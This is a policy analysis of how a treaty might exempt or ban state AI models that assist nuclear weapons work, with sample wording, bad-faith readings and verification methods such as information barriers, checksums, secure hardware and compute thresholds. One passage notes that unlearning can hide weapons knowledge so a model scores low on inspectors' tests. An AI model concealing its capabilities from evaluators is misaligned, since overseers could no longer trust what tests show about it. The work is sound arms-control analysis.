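*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that neither a model's architecture nor the computing used to train it makes it a weapon. It can become one when someone intentionally develops, modifies or deploys it for military effect. The paper draws on the law of war, which requires states to review new weapons for their effects and foreseeable use. This is a good argument against judging models by size, but it is less helpful for a laboratory's AI assistant, because a physicist might use the same assistant to study a safety problem and to improve a weapon design.

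The choices combine into five main forms of rule, all of which apply the ban to private users. The grouping is this report's own. Campaigners have published wording close to the strictest form, and the other four adapt existing treaties and laws. The comparison covers only nuclear weapons, because a new state exemption should not change the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

### Leaving state models out

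The simplest exemption would copy the defense exclusions in European AI law. Companies would still have to keep their public models from helping with weapons, but no rule would apply to a government's own models and no inspector would enter a weapons laboratory. Nuclear-armed states would therefore have little reason to refuse the ban.

An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy gives another reason for leaving states alone. It calls AI a "general-purpose enabling capability" that does not suit the usual method of arms control, which is to count weapons and cap their number. Inspectors cannot count the advice a model gives the way they count missiles.

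However, the exempt models would have the most weapons knowledge. A stolen model would also endanger countries that had no say in building it. The exemption could also expand, because a government could call almost any model a defense model, and a company could escape the ban by selling its product to a ministry.

The drafter could reduce these risks by exempting state models from the ban on helping while still requiring governments to guard the weights. Governments already want to protect their secrets, so this duty would be a small burden. This approach would not satisfy anyone who objects to the weapons work itself.

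### Forbidding only transfer

A transfer rule would extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance to every country and every recipient, including private groups. It could also explicitly cover the weights, the use of a running model, and the model's answers, all of which carry the knowledge. It could treat publishing the weights as a transfer to everyone.

Nuclear-armed states would lose little from such a ban. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, already says that only the US government receives answers from the commercial model on its classified computers. The main exception is cooperation between the United States and Britain, which would need its own clause.

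States without nuclear weapons have a stronger reason to object. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they agreed not to acquire such weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Heather Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, writes that disputes over when and why states should give up their weapons have troubled this "grand bargain" for decades. A transfer rule would add another restriction and give these states nothing new in return. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a complaint about chip controls and limits on open models, but the same complaint would apply to a transfer rule.

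A supporter can answer that weapons knowledge becomes more dangerous as it spreads, so a rule that stops the spread is worthwhile even if it leaves an existing unfairness in place. That is a reasonable defense of the rule as one part of a larger deal. Berke and colleagues recommend that governments restricting access to dangerous capabilities also reduce states' incentives to want them.

### Permitting by purpose

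The Chemical Weapons Convention permits dangerous chemicals for listed purposes. A treaty on AI could treat weapons models the same way, for example by allowing their use for safety, dismantlement and forensics but not for designing new warheads. This approach comes closest to addressing what people disagree about, since few would object to a model that helps technicians take a warhead apart safely.

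A false claim about a model's purpose would be hard to expose, because the same weights can serve every purpose and models have no equivalent of the convention's limits on quantity.

Iran shows how a dispute over purpose might go. Gorwitz and colleagues, in a study for the Institute for Science and International Security, surveyed several hundred Iranian scientific papers and examined 157 of them closely. They concluded that Iran was likely violating the ban on weapon modeling under cover of civilian and non-nuclear military work. But Iranian scientists had published these papers openly, and the methods in them could have peaceful uses, so papers like these can justify suspicion but can't prove what a government intends. The institute itself calls such cover stories "often difficult to assess or see through".

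A purpose rule would be easier to apply if it depended on something outside the computer. The treaty could forbid the use of AI on any warhead type that did not exist on a certain date. A new warhead eventually needs money, factories and flight tests, so other countries might notice it, though they would still have to show that AI had helped with it. New warheads would also be much easier to notice in the United States, which publishes detailed budget requests, than in China or Russia.

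### Permitting a few declared facilities

A treaty could instead limit where weapons models run. Each state could declare a fixed number of sites, disconnect them from outside networks and keep every copy of its weapons models' weights there. This approach borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule of a single small facility. Neither of the two best-known red-line proposals includes it.

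Under a purpose rule, someone who discovers a weapons-trained model must also show what the state meant to do with it. A facility rule removes the need to show intent, because any such model outside a declared site is a violation. A leaked document or a defector could be enough to prove the violation. The facility rule also reduces the chances for theft by keeping fewer copies in fewer places.

A second copy would be easy to hide, though. Livermore's classified language model needed only four graphics processors, which would fit in a closet. Countries would also find it hard to agree on the number of sites. The United States has three weapons laboratories and wants its weapons factories to share a classified cloud, so it would reject a limit of one site, but a limit high enough to suit it would barely constrain most other countries.

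The facility rule also allows any kind of weapons work at a declared site, including new designs, so it would not slow an arms race. It is useful because it contains the models and lets other countries argue about where the weights are, which is a matter of fact, instead of about motives.

### Forbidding everyone

The published red lines come closest to this form, since neither IDAIS nor the *Global Call* exempts governments. Some campaigners also want to end the weapons programs. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July and urged world leaders to halt both the AI and the nuclear arms races. A government that halted both would not need an exemption.

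A universal ban treats all states equally and does not require inspectors to judge motives. It is also the most consistent response to the risk of theft, because a stolen weapons model is dangerous no matter which government trained it.

The governments that matter most would probably refuse to join. Heather Williams observes that states have given up weapons they no longer needed but have "almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". Several states now seem to value nuclear weapons more. Perry World House notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that France announced a larger arsenal in March.

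A supporter of a total ban could reply that it would require much less than disarmament. The United States maintained its weapons for three decades without explosive tests or language models, and Aires Tide is only weak evidence that AI can speed up warhead design. Governments would lose less by giving up the models now than after they rely on them. This is a good argument for negotiating early. But US officials already expect large gains from AI and fear falling behind, so they would want strong evidence that Russia and China had given up their models too.

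A total ban would also forbid governments from keeping models for tracing bomb debris or testing public chatbots. Most drafters would want to permit those uses, so they would still have to decide which purposes or places the ban should cover.

### Six cases under the five rules

The table assumes that every country involved has joined the treaty. The "tester's model" is a hypothetical model that a government would train on secret answers to grade the replies of public models. NNSA's staff did this grading themselves when they tested Claude.

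| Case | State models left out | Transfer only | By purpose | Declared facilities | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock commercial model on a classified machine, for weapons work | Allowed | Allowed, if supply to one's own government is not a transfer | Allowed for listed purposes | Allowed at a declared site | Forbidden |
| Model trained on a laboratory's weapons data | Allowed | Allowed if kept at home | Allowed for listed purposes | Allowed at a declared site | Forbidden |
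| The same company's public model, if it helps with weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tester's model | Allowed | Allowed, if only safe results leave | Allowed if testing is listed | Allowed at a declared site | Forbidden without an exception |
| Laboratory-trained model sent to a nuclear-armed ally | Allowed | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed for listed purposes | Allowed only between declared sites | Forbidden |
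| Similar model in a state without nuclear weapons | Allowed by the ban | Allowed by the ban, if homemade | Allowed only for purposes such as forensics | Depends on who may declare a site | Forbidden |

The answer for the public model is the same in every column. Governments could therefore follow Amodei's advice to start small by agreeing on a rule for public models first and negotiating over their own models later, though the later negotiation might never happen.

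The rules barely distinguish a stock model, such as o3, from one trained on weapons data, although theft of the weapons-trained model would be much worse. Someone who stole o3 would get roughly what OpenAI already has, but a model trained on weapons data may give them part of the test archive. A drafter worried mainly about theft should put the strictest storage requirements on weights trained on weapons data and on any secret files connected to a stock model.

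The last row shows a serious gap in the two most permissive rules, which would let a state without nuclear weapons train a weapons model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids such a state to make a bomb, but lawyers could dispute whether training a model counts as making one. The Iran deal avoided this ambiguity by banning the modeling itself. To close the gap, an exemption for state models should cover only weapons that the state already has.

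### The dispute over "legitimate" purposes

Governments with weapons laboratories are likely to ask for an exemption for "legitimate" work. Calling the work legitimate obscures the disagreement about whether their weapons are legitimate at all.

Almost anyone can accept the laboratories' work to keep nuclear weapons from exploding by accident, even a government that wants to abolish the weapons. Work on reliability is more contentious. Reliability means confidence that a weapon would work if a leader ordered its use, which supporters of deterrence consider essential and supporters of disarmament want to do without.

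One argument for reliability work might appeal to both sides. A laboratory that trusts its simulations has less reason to ask for explosive tests, and renewed testing would harm everyone's security. If AI increases that trust, it could help preserve the pause in testing. But the pause lasted for decades without AI, so the argument supports permitting AI for maintenance but doesn't show that it is necessary.

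New designs are the hardest to defend, but it is difficult to say when a modified warhead becomes a new one. If a supplier stops making a material used in an old warhead, and engineers choose a substitute and check it by simulation, the weapon is slightly different. After enough of these changes, the warhead is arguably new. One possible test is whether the changed weapon can do something militarily that the old one could not, such as destroying a different kind of target. By this test, replacing a worn-out part would not make a warhead new. The "bespoke" weapons that NNSA's administrator wants would probably count as new, and a more accurate weapon might or might not.

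The duty to negotiate on disarmament creates another problem, because a permanent exemption for maintaining nuclear weapons would suggest that the weapons themselves are permanent. It would be hard to persuade states to accept such an exemption when they are already frustrated that three review conferences in a row ended without consensus.

An expiry date on any state exemption would help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers ending an agreement to restrict AI through a fixed time limit followed by a vote on extension, and lists easy verification and good precedent among the advantages. If a state exemption had the same limit, states with weapons models would have to win a vote to keep them.

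Finke also warns that developers who expect a rule to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare. A laboratory that expected to lose its exemption might hurry to finish its designs. Nuclear-armed states would also dislike giving other countries a vote on how they maintain their arsenals.

It is also unclear which states could use the exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state would exclude India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which would then have little reason to join. An exemption for any state that has nuclear weapons would include them, but it would seem to reward North Korea for building a bomb. A clause allowing every state to maintain "its existing weapons" would formally treat all states equally, but most have no nuclear weapons to maintain.

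No wording can remove this inequality, because only some states have nuclear weapons. The treaty can avoid endorsing it by listing permitted activities without calling them legitimate and by stating that it recognizes no right to possess nuclear weapons. It could also offer the other states something useful, such as AI tools for radiation emergencies or the warning signs that weapons experts develop for filtering public models.

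### Fusion and reactor research

A ban also has to leave peaceful nuclear science alone. Biological arms control shows the risk of going too far. According to Lewis, past efforts even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

Livermore's MADA system, whose AI agents design fuel capsules for fusion research, is a good test of any definition. One option is to ban any model that has been trained on data from designing, making or testing a nuclear explosive, or connected to a program that simulates one. MADA as its developers describe it would be outside the ban, and so would a company's model for designing power reactors. If a laboratory connected MADA's agents to a classified weapon code, the ban would apply immediately, even though the weights had not changed.

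This definition suits states that have weapons data but works less well for a state that has none, because its scientists might build a useful weapons assistant from public physics alone. For such a state, the drafter would need to test instead whether the model can answer questions that matter only for weapons. Writing those questions would raise the same secrecy problems as testing public models.

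### Sample wording

The text below is an illustration that no government or campaign has proposed. It combines a ban on transfer with declared facilities, because these two measures depend least on judging motives, and adds a limit on the models' purpose.

> The ban on AI help with nuclear weapons does not apply to a model that a State Party uses to maintain the safety, security and reliability of the nuclear weapons it possessed when this treaty opened for signature, if the State Party (a) runs the model only at facilities it has declared; (b) keeps every copy of the weights at those facilities; (c) gives no other state or person the weights, the use of the model, or its answers about weapons; and (d) does not use the model to give any weapon a new military capability. "Model" includes the files a model can search and the programs it can run. This exemption does not cover chemical or biological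 weapons, and it recognizes no right to possess nuclear weapons. This exemption ends after ten years unless the parties vote to renew it.

The text would stop the United States from sending a weapons model to Britain, so both countries would ask to change paragraph 1(c). The text also leaves out testers and forensic laboratories, which would need their own exemption.

A state acting in bad faith would look for the most generous reading of each phrase.

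| Phrase | Bad-faith reading | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "reliable" | A new warhead is more reliable than an old one, so designing it is maintenance | List the permitted activities |
| "weapons it possessed" | Every future version of an old type is still the old type | Name the existing types and limit changes to them |
| "facilities it has declared" | A whole city, or a cloud with servers in many places, is one facility | Require an address for each site and cap the number |
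| "every copy of the weights" | A second model trained on the first one's answers is not a copy | Include any model trained on those answers |
| "no other state or person" | A contractor is part of the state, and so is anyone the contractor hires | Name the contractors and bind them to the same rules |
| "does not use the model" | Physicists may learn from the model and then design a new weapon without it | Forbid using its answers in new designs |
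| "new military capability" | A warhead that evades better defenses only preserves an old capability | Define capability by target and effect, though disputes would remain |

Some of these readings are not obviously dishonest. An official who believes in deterrence might think that a warhead has to change to remain as effective as before. The repairs would also give a state's rivals useful information, because the state would have to name its warhead types, sites and contractors. Honest states would reveal the most, since a dishonest one could leave something off the list.

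A state without nuclear weapons cannot use the exemption, so it would instead claim that its model is for fusion, reactors or conventional explosives and that the ban doesn't apply. Gorwitz and colleagues accuse Iran of using similar cover. Better wording in the exemption would not help, because the dispute would be about how the ban defines weapons help.

The treaty would probably also need a withdrawal clause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it cites extraordinary events, and the UN still does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal. For a general limit on AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly a rival could build a large data center. That reasoning does not apply to weapons models, which a state with a digital archive could train in a few days. The treaty could require a much longer notice period, based on the years it takes to turn a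 design into working warheads.

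## Checking compliance without exposing weapon designs

A treaty that confined weapons models to declared facilities would need inspectors who could tell a model trained on decades of weapon tests from one that drafts emails. They couldn't do this without questioning the model, but questioning it would let them learn the secrets in its training data.

Inspections raise a legal problem as well as a secrecy problem. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance logically extends to what nuclear-weapon states show an international agency. A US official who let an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons query a weapons model freely might therefore violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty while proving compliance with another treaty.

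Arms control negotiators have dealt with versions of this problem since the 1970s, for uranium, chemicals, plutonium and whole warheads. Their solutions work less well for model weights, mainly because weights can be copied.

### Uranium in submarines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. These checks are called safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does let these countries use nuclear material for other military purposes, chiefly submarine reactors, and no navy wants foreign inspectors studying those. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, sets out a procedure for such cases:

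1. The state tells the agency about the activity. It makes clear that it has not promised to keep this material for peaceful use, and that it will not make weapons from it while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the agency agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
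4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency's agreement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors know how much uranium went in and can compare that with how much comes out, possibly decades later.

The clause is about half a century old, but no country appears to have completed an arrangement under it. Australia, which plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, was still negotiating one in June 2026 (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). South Korea formally asked to begin talks that September (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026).

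Rauf (2026) argues that these two programs and Brazil's will exploit "critical weaknesses" in the safeguards system. In a document circulated by the IAEA, critics object that Australia would receive weapon-grade uranium outside safeguards. Australia and its partners reply that the agency will still be able to confirm that nobody has diverted declared material or misused declared facilities. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has tried the procedure.

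A state could declare a weapons model in much the same way, giving its location and dates of use but nothing about its contents. The declaration would provide the list of sites that a facility rule needs. But the accounting in step 3 would mean little, because a model's weights can be copied elsewhere without anything going missing from the declared laboratory, whereas a tonne of uranium in a submarine is missing from the storeroom.

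### Inspections with the computers logged off

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. Only specially designated inspectors may carry one out, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through a procedure called managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, limit sample tests to checking whether certain chemicals are present, and ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random to inspect. It must also make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it hid does not violate the treaty.

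Choosing rooms at random would work well for AI inspections, since a laboratory with several computer rooms could not know which ones to clean up. But managed access also allows the host to log off the computers that an AI inspector needs to examine. A covered server leaves no residue comparable to the traces of nerve agent that a chemist can find by swabbing a pipe next to a covered machine.

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, though its members have repeatedly asked the organization that enforces it to stay ready for one (OPCW, 2025). The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating, but governments seem very reluctant to accuse each other openly. They would probably be even more reluctant if the site were a nuclear weapons laboratory and the accuser had one too.

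### Pass-or-fail measurements

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system for permanently monitoring plutonium from dismantled weapons, some of it still in secret shapes. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for this Trilateral Initiative, reports that the group first looked for a measurement that could not reveal a secret no matter what the inspector did with it. The group found none and settled on "information barriers".

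An information barrier is a closed instrument that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail". The instrument would check whether each container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. The group chose not to try to prove that the contents were warhead parts, which would have posed much greater security problems. It planned its sampling around the possibility that a state would take back about 1% of the monitored material, an amount the group thought could signal a strategic change.

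By November 2001 the two governments were close to settling on a model agreement. Then the Bush and Putin administrations lost interest. They declared the initiative a success in 2002 and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Scientists later finished a prototype of the instrument and demonstrated it in 2009. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that states could still use the model agreement.

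The failure was mostly political, but the initiative also left a technical problem unsolved. The host has to trust that the instrument does not record secrets, and the inspector has to trust that it does not display "pass" for everything, so each side has reason to be suspicious of an instrument the other builds.

A similar instrument for AI would be a sealed computer that tests a model on secret questions about weapons and displays only whether its score is above a limit. A high score would prove that the model has weapons knowledge, but a low score would prove much less, because unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. The plutonium test had less of this weakness because the owner wanted to pass. Under a ban on AI help with weapons, the owner of a supposed fusion or cancer model would want it to score low.

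The two sides would also have to agree on the test questions. These could reveal secrets, as with NNSA's tests of Claude, but neither side would trust a test it had not seen.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a physical version that can show two objects are the same without showing what either looks like (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016).

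Neutrons fired through a warhead would normally produce an image of its insides. To prevent this, the host privately preloads the detectors with the negative of that image. Suppose a detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way, but only 700 get through the warhead at that spot (invented figures). The host preloads that detector with 500 counts. After the test it shows about 1,200, as does every other detector, so the image is blank. If the object is a fake, the counts are uneven and the inspector sees a pattern.

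A dishonest host could prepare negatives that match the fakes. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, and one of the objects is a reference warhead, perhaps taken from a missile that the inspector picked. If there are n objects and a mismatch escapes notice with probability β, the host's chance of getting away with it is at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

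With ten objects and β = 0.1, the chance that cheating goes undetected is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. Three independent rounds would reduce it to 0.19³, or about 0.7%. A host who cheats also risks revealing the secret, because the image is blank only if everything matches.

Philippe and colleagues used detectors in which neutrons make visible bubbles in a liquid, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The method distinguished one arrangement of metal cubes from four altered ones. They tested it from one angle and at one neutron energy, so the experiment was much simpler than inspecting a real warhead would be.

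Comparing two files of weights is much easier, and takes minutes with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If Los Alamos declared that it ran o3 exactly as OpenAI delivered it, OpenAI could give the inspectors the checksum of the original to compare with that of the laboratory's copy. A match would show that nobody had trained that copy on weapons data, without anyone asking the model a question. It would not show which secret files the model could search, or whether the computer kept running the same file after the inspectors left.

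This comparison works only for a stock model, because a model trained on a laboratory's own archive has no trusted original to compare it with. A perfect match between two copies also provides no evidence about a third.

### Proposals for checking AI computers

Researchers have suggested many ways to verify international agreements on AI, nearly all with the largest commercial models in mind. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that an inspector has to confirm four things: that a state's reports of how it used its computers are accurate, that those uses obey the rules, that the reported computers did nothing else, and that there are no unreported computers.

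The study identifies six fairly independent ways of checking compliance: security features inside AI chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. But it covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. It mentions that states might want to verify a ban on training military models with weapons data, and concedes that "small-scale AI may often suffice" for narrow military uses. Weapons laboratories are difficult to check because their work may fall below the scale the study covers.

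| Method | What it could show about an air-gapped weapons computer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | How many chips are at the site, and whether any have left | What the chips do, and chips nobody declared |
| Sealed records of weights | Whether the state has changed its records since depositing them | Models it never recorded |
| Secure hardware | Some facts about training and where the weights may go | Any computer without the hardware |
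| Power and network monitoring | Large jobs that don't match the declared use | Short training runs |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, copies and purposes | Projects known to a few loyal people |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. At Los Alamos, they could count Venado's chips without seeing any of the questions put to the AI models. A service as small as Livermore's, which uses four graphics processors, would be harder to find.

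Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, chips in a group of 128 could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for answering questions but not for taking part in a large training run. This would not restrict Chandler, the laboratories' own model, because Carlson's team trained its largest version on 64 chips, which would fit inside one group.

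Another proposal is to track chips remotely by changing their built-in software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats this only as a supplement to other checks. Remote tracking would be even less useful for an air-gapped computer, because a person would have to carry the tracking data out.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a "warhead passport" that could be adapted to model weights. Whenever a warhead moves or enters maintenance, its owner gives the other side a code computed from the secret record of the event. The code reveals nothing about the record, but it will no longer match if the owner later changes the record. Each code also depends on the one before, so nobody can rewrite the history undetected. The other side can occasionally challenge the owner to open a record. Each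 code comes with a mathematical proof that the event obeyed the treaty. The system combines American and Russian methods of computing codes, so neither country has to trust the other's method.

A laboratory could do the same each time it saved a new version of a model, and inspectors could later ask to check that the files at the site matched the codes. But a state can leave something out. Perry expects governments to keep honest warhead records because false ones could lead to a lost or stolen weapon. A laboratory also has reason to keep track of its weights, but a second copy on a hidden computer would not create the same confusion as a warhead in the wrong bunker.

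**Secure hardware.** *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes the proposal that best fits a weapons laboratory, which is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor would check what the chip does and sign statements about it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a military data center could stay completely air-gapped and release only minimal statements of compliance. These might cover how much computing a training run used or whether it included particular kinds of data. The hardware might also prevent anyone from moving the model's weights to an unapproved chip.

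This would give other countries much better information than a visit, but it would pose a harder version of the problem that the Trilateral Initiative left unsolved. A laboratory would have to let foreigners help design, or at least examine, a device installed in its most secret computer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply overlapping parts, so that neither has to trust the other's. But they warn that stealing a powerful model might require compromising only one device, and that the hardware provides no assurance about computers that lack it.

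To recognize weapons data, the hardware would also need a description of it, and a precise description might be secret. A cruder rule, such as a ban on all further training on that computer, would avoid the problem. That rule would suit a laboratory that only wanted to run a company's finished model, but not one that wanted to train its own.

None of the hardware is ready for this use. Baker and colleagues would rely on chip features whose current versions they expect attackers could hack, and Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first.

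Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. The superintelligence agreement predicts that whistleblowers would come forward, because states would sign such a treaty only if concern about AI were widespread. Whistleblowing is less likely at a weapons laboratory, which hires people who believe in its work and can keep secrets. An American employee who discloses Restricted Data may also go to prison. Baker and colleagues doubt that methods that rely on staff would reliably detect small-scale use of a model, because so few people need to know about it.

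A treaty could make reporting easier by protecting employees who tell inspectors where a model runs but not what information it contains. A system administrator could then report an undeclared copy without describing a weapon.

### Venado and the training thresholds

Some AI rules use the amount of computing in a training run as a sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The act doesn't apply to military models, but a treaty might use the same threshold.

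Los Alamos National Laboratory lists 2,560 Grace Hopper chips in Venado. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the number format most common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. If Los Alamos used the whole machine for nothing but training for 90 days, the total would be

2,560 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Venado would therefore take about 113 days at full capacity to reach the threshold, so a three-month run would stay just below it. With less precise, 8-bit numbers, its chips run about twice as fast and could pass 10²⁵ in about 57 days. El Capitan, which has more than 40,000 chips of similar speed, could do it in about a week. A threshold would thus cover an attempt by the laboratories to train a frontier-scale model from scratch.

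The threshold would not cover the training the laboratories are actually doing. The two-hour training job on Sandia's documents takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 80,000 times less than the threshold. The whole Venado supercomputer could do it in about two minutes.

Monitoring a computer's total use would not help much. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of everything Venado did in those 90 days, the remaining 1% would be 8 × 10²² FLOP, enough to repeat the Sandia training more than 600 times. A rule with a much lower threshold, say 10²⁰ FLOP, would cover the Sandia training, but also a great deal of ordinary work at universities and small companies.

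A treaty could also count the computing used to train the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Meta's training adds about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total would still fall short. Carlson's team has checked that its software also works with the 405-billion-parameter version, for which the total would be about 3.6 × 10²⁵. But this would treat every hospital or bakery that adapted the larger model like a weapons laboratory. A rule for weapons models has to depend on their data or purpose, which are harder to check than the size of a computer.

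### What inspectors could confirm

Declared sites are the easiest to check. Inspectors can confirm that a site exists, count its chips, look for outside connections and compare stock models with their originals. A list of sites might help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The locations of most weapons laboratories are already public.

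Anyone with access to a public model can test whether it refuses to help with weapons, but judging its more sophisticated answers requires secret knowledge. Inspectors could also ask whether a company runs a filter such as Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and test the filter with prompts the company has not seen.

A ban on transferring model weights can be only partly verified. Secure hardware could one day keep weights on approved chips, and until then inspectors could examine how a laboratory controls disks and network connections. If a suspicious model appeared in another country, investigators might compare it with the laboratory's sealed records. A thief could defeat a simple comparison by changing a single number in the file, because the checksum would no longer match. The laboratory could compare the two sets of weights number by number and would probably recognize its own model, but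 it might not want to admit the match.

No current method can establish what information a secret model contains without exposing some of it. Inspectors also cannot determine the model's purpose from the computer, so a treaty limiting what such models are used for would still depend on outside evidence, such as flight tests.

### How cheating would come to light

Such evidence can take years to arrive, as it did in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons and sites, and inspectors worked there for years. After the government fell in December 2024, its successor began to cooperate. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved in the old program (Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026)). Inspectors had also been told that one military base held undeclared items, some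 of which might count as chemical weapons. When they reached the base in January 2026, they saw 14 large storage containers (OPCW (2026)).

Those inspectors could look for containers, but a model could be erased as quickly as a disk can be wiped, so a violation would more likely come to light through people or mistakes. An engineer might defect with a list of sites. A hacker might steal the weights and publish them. A scientist might describe a method in a paper without realizing that it revealed the violation, or a laboratory might order far more graphics processors than its declared work needs. A new warhead could also appear sooner than expected, but that would be weak evidence by itself, since better simulations or more money could explain it.

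Most of these signs would be ambiguous, so the treaty would need an agreed way to respond. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to the computers in question. They also note that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. That would be particularly useful here, because a government can nearly always cite secrecy to keep inspectors away from a weapons computer. The treaty would have to specify the minimum checks that states can't refuse on grounds of secrecy, such as counting the chips and checking sealed records, and require states to keep those records for decades.
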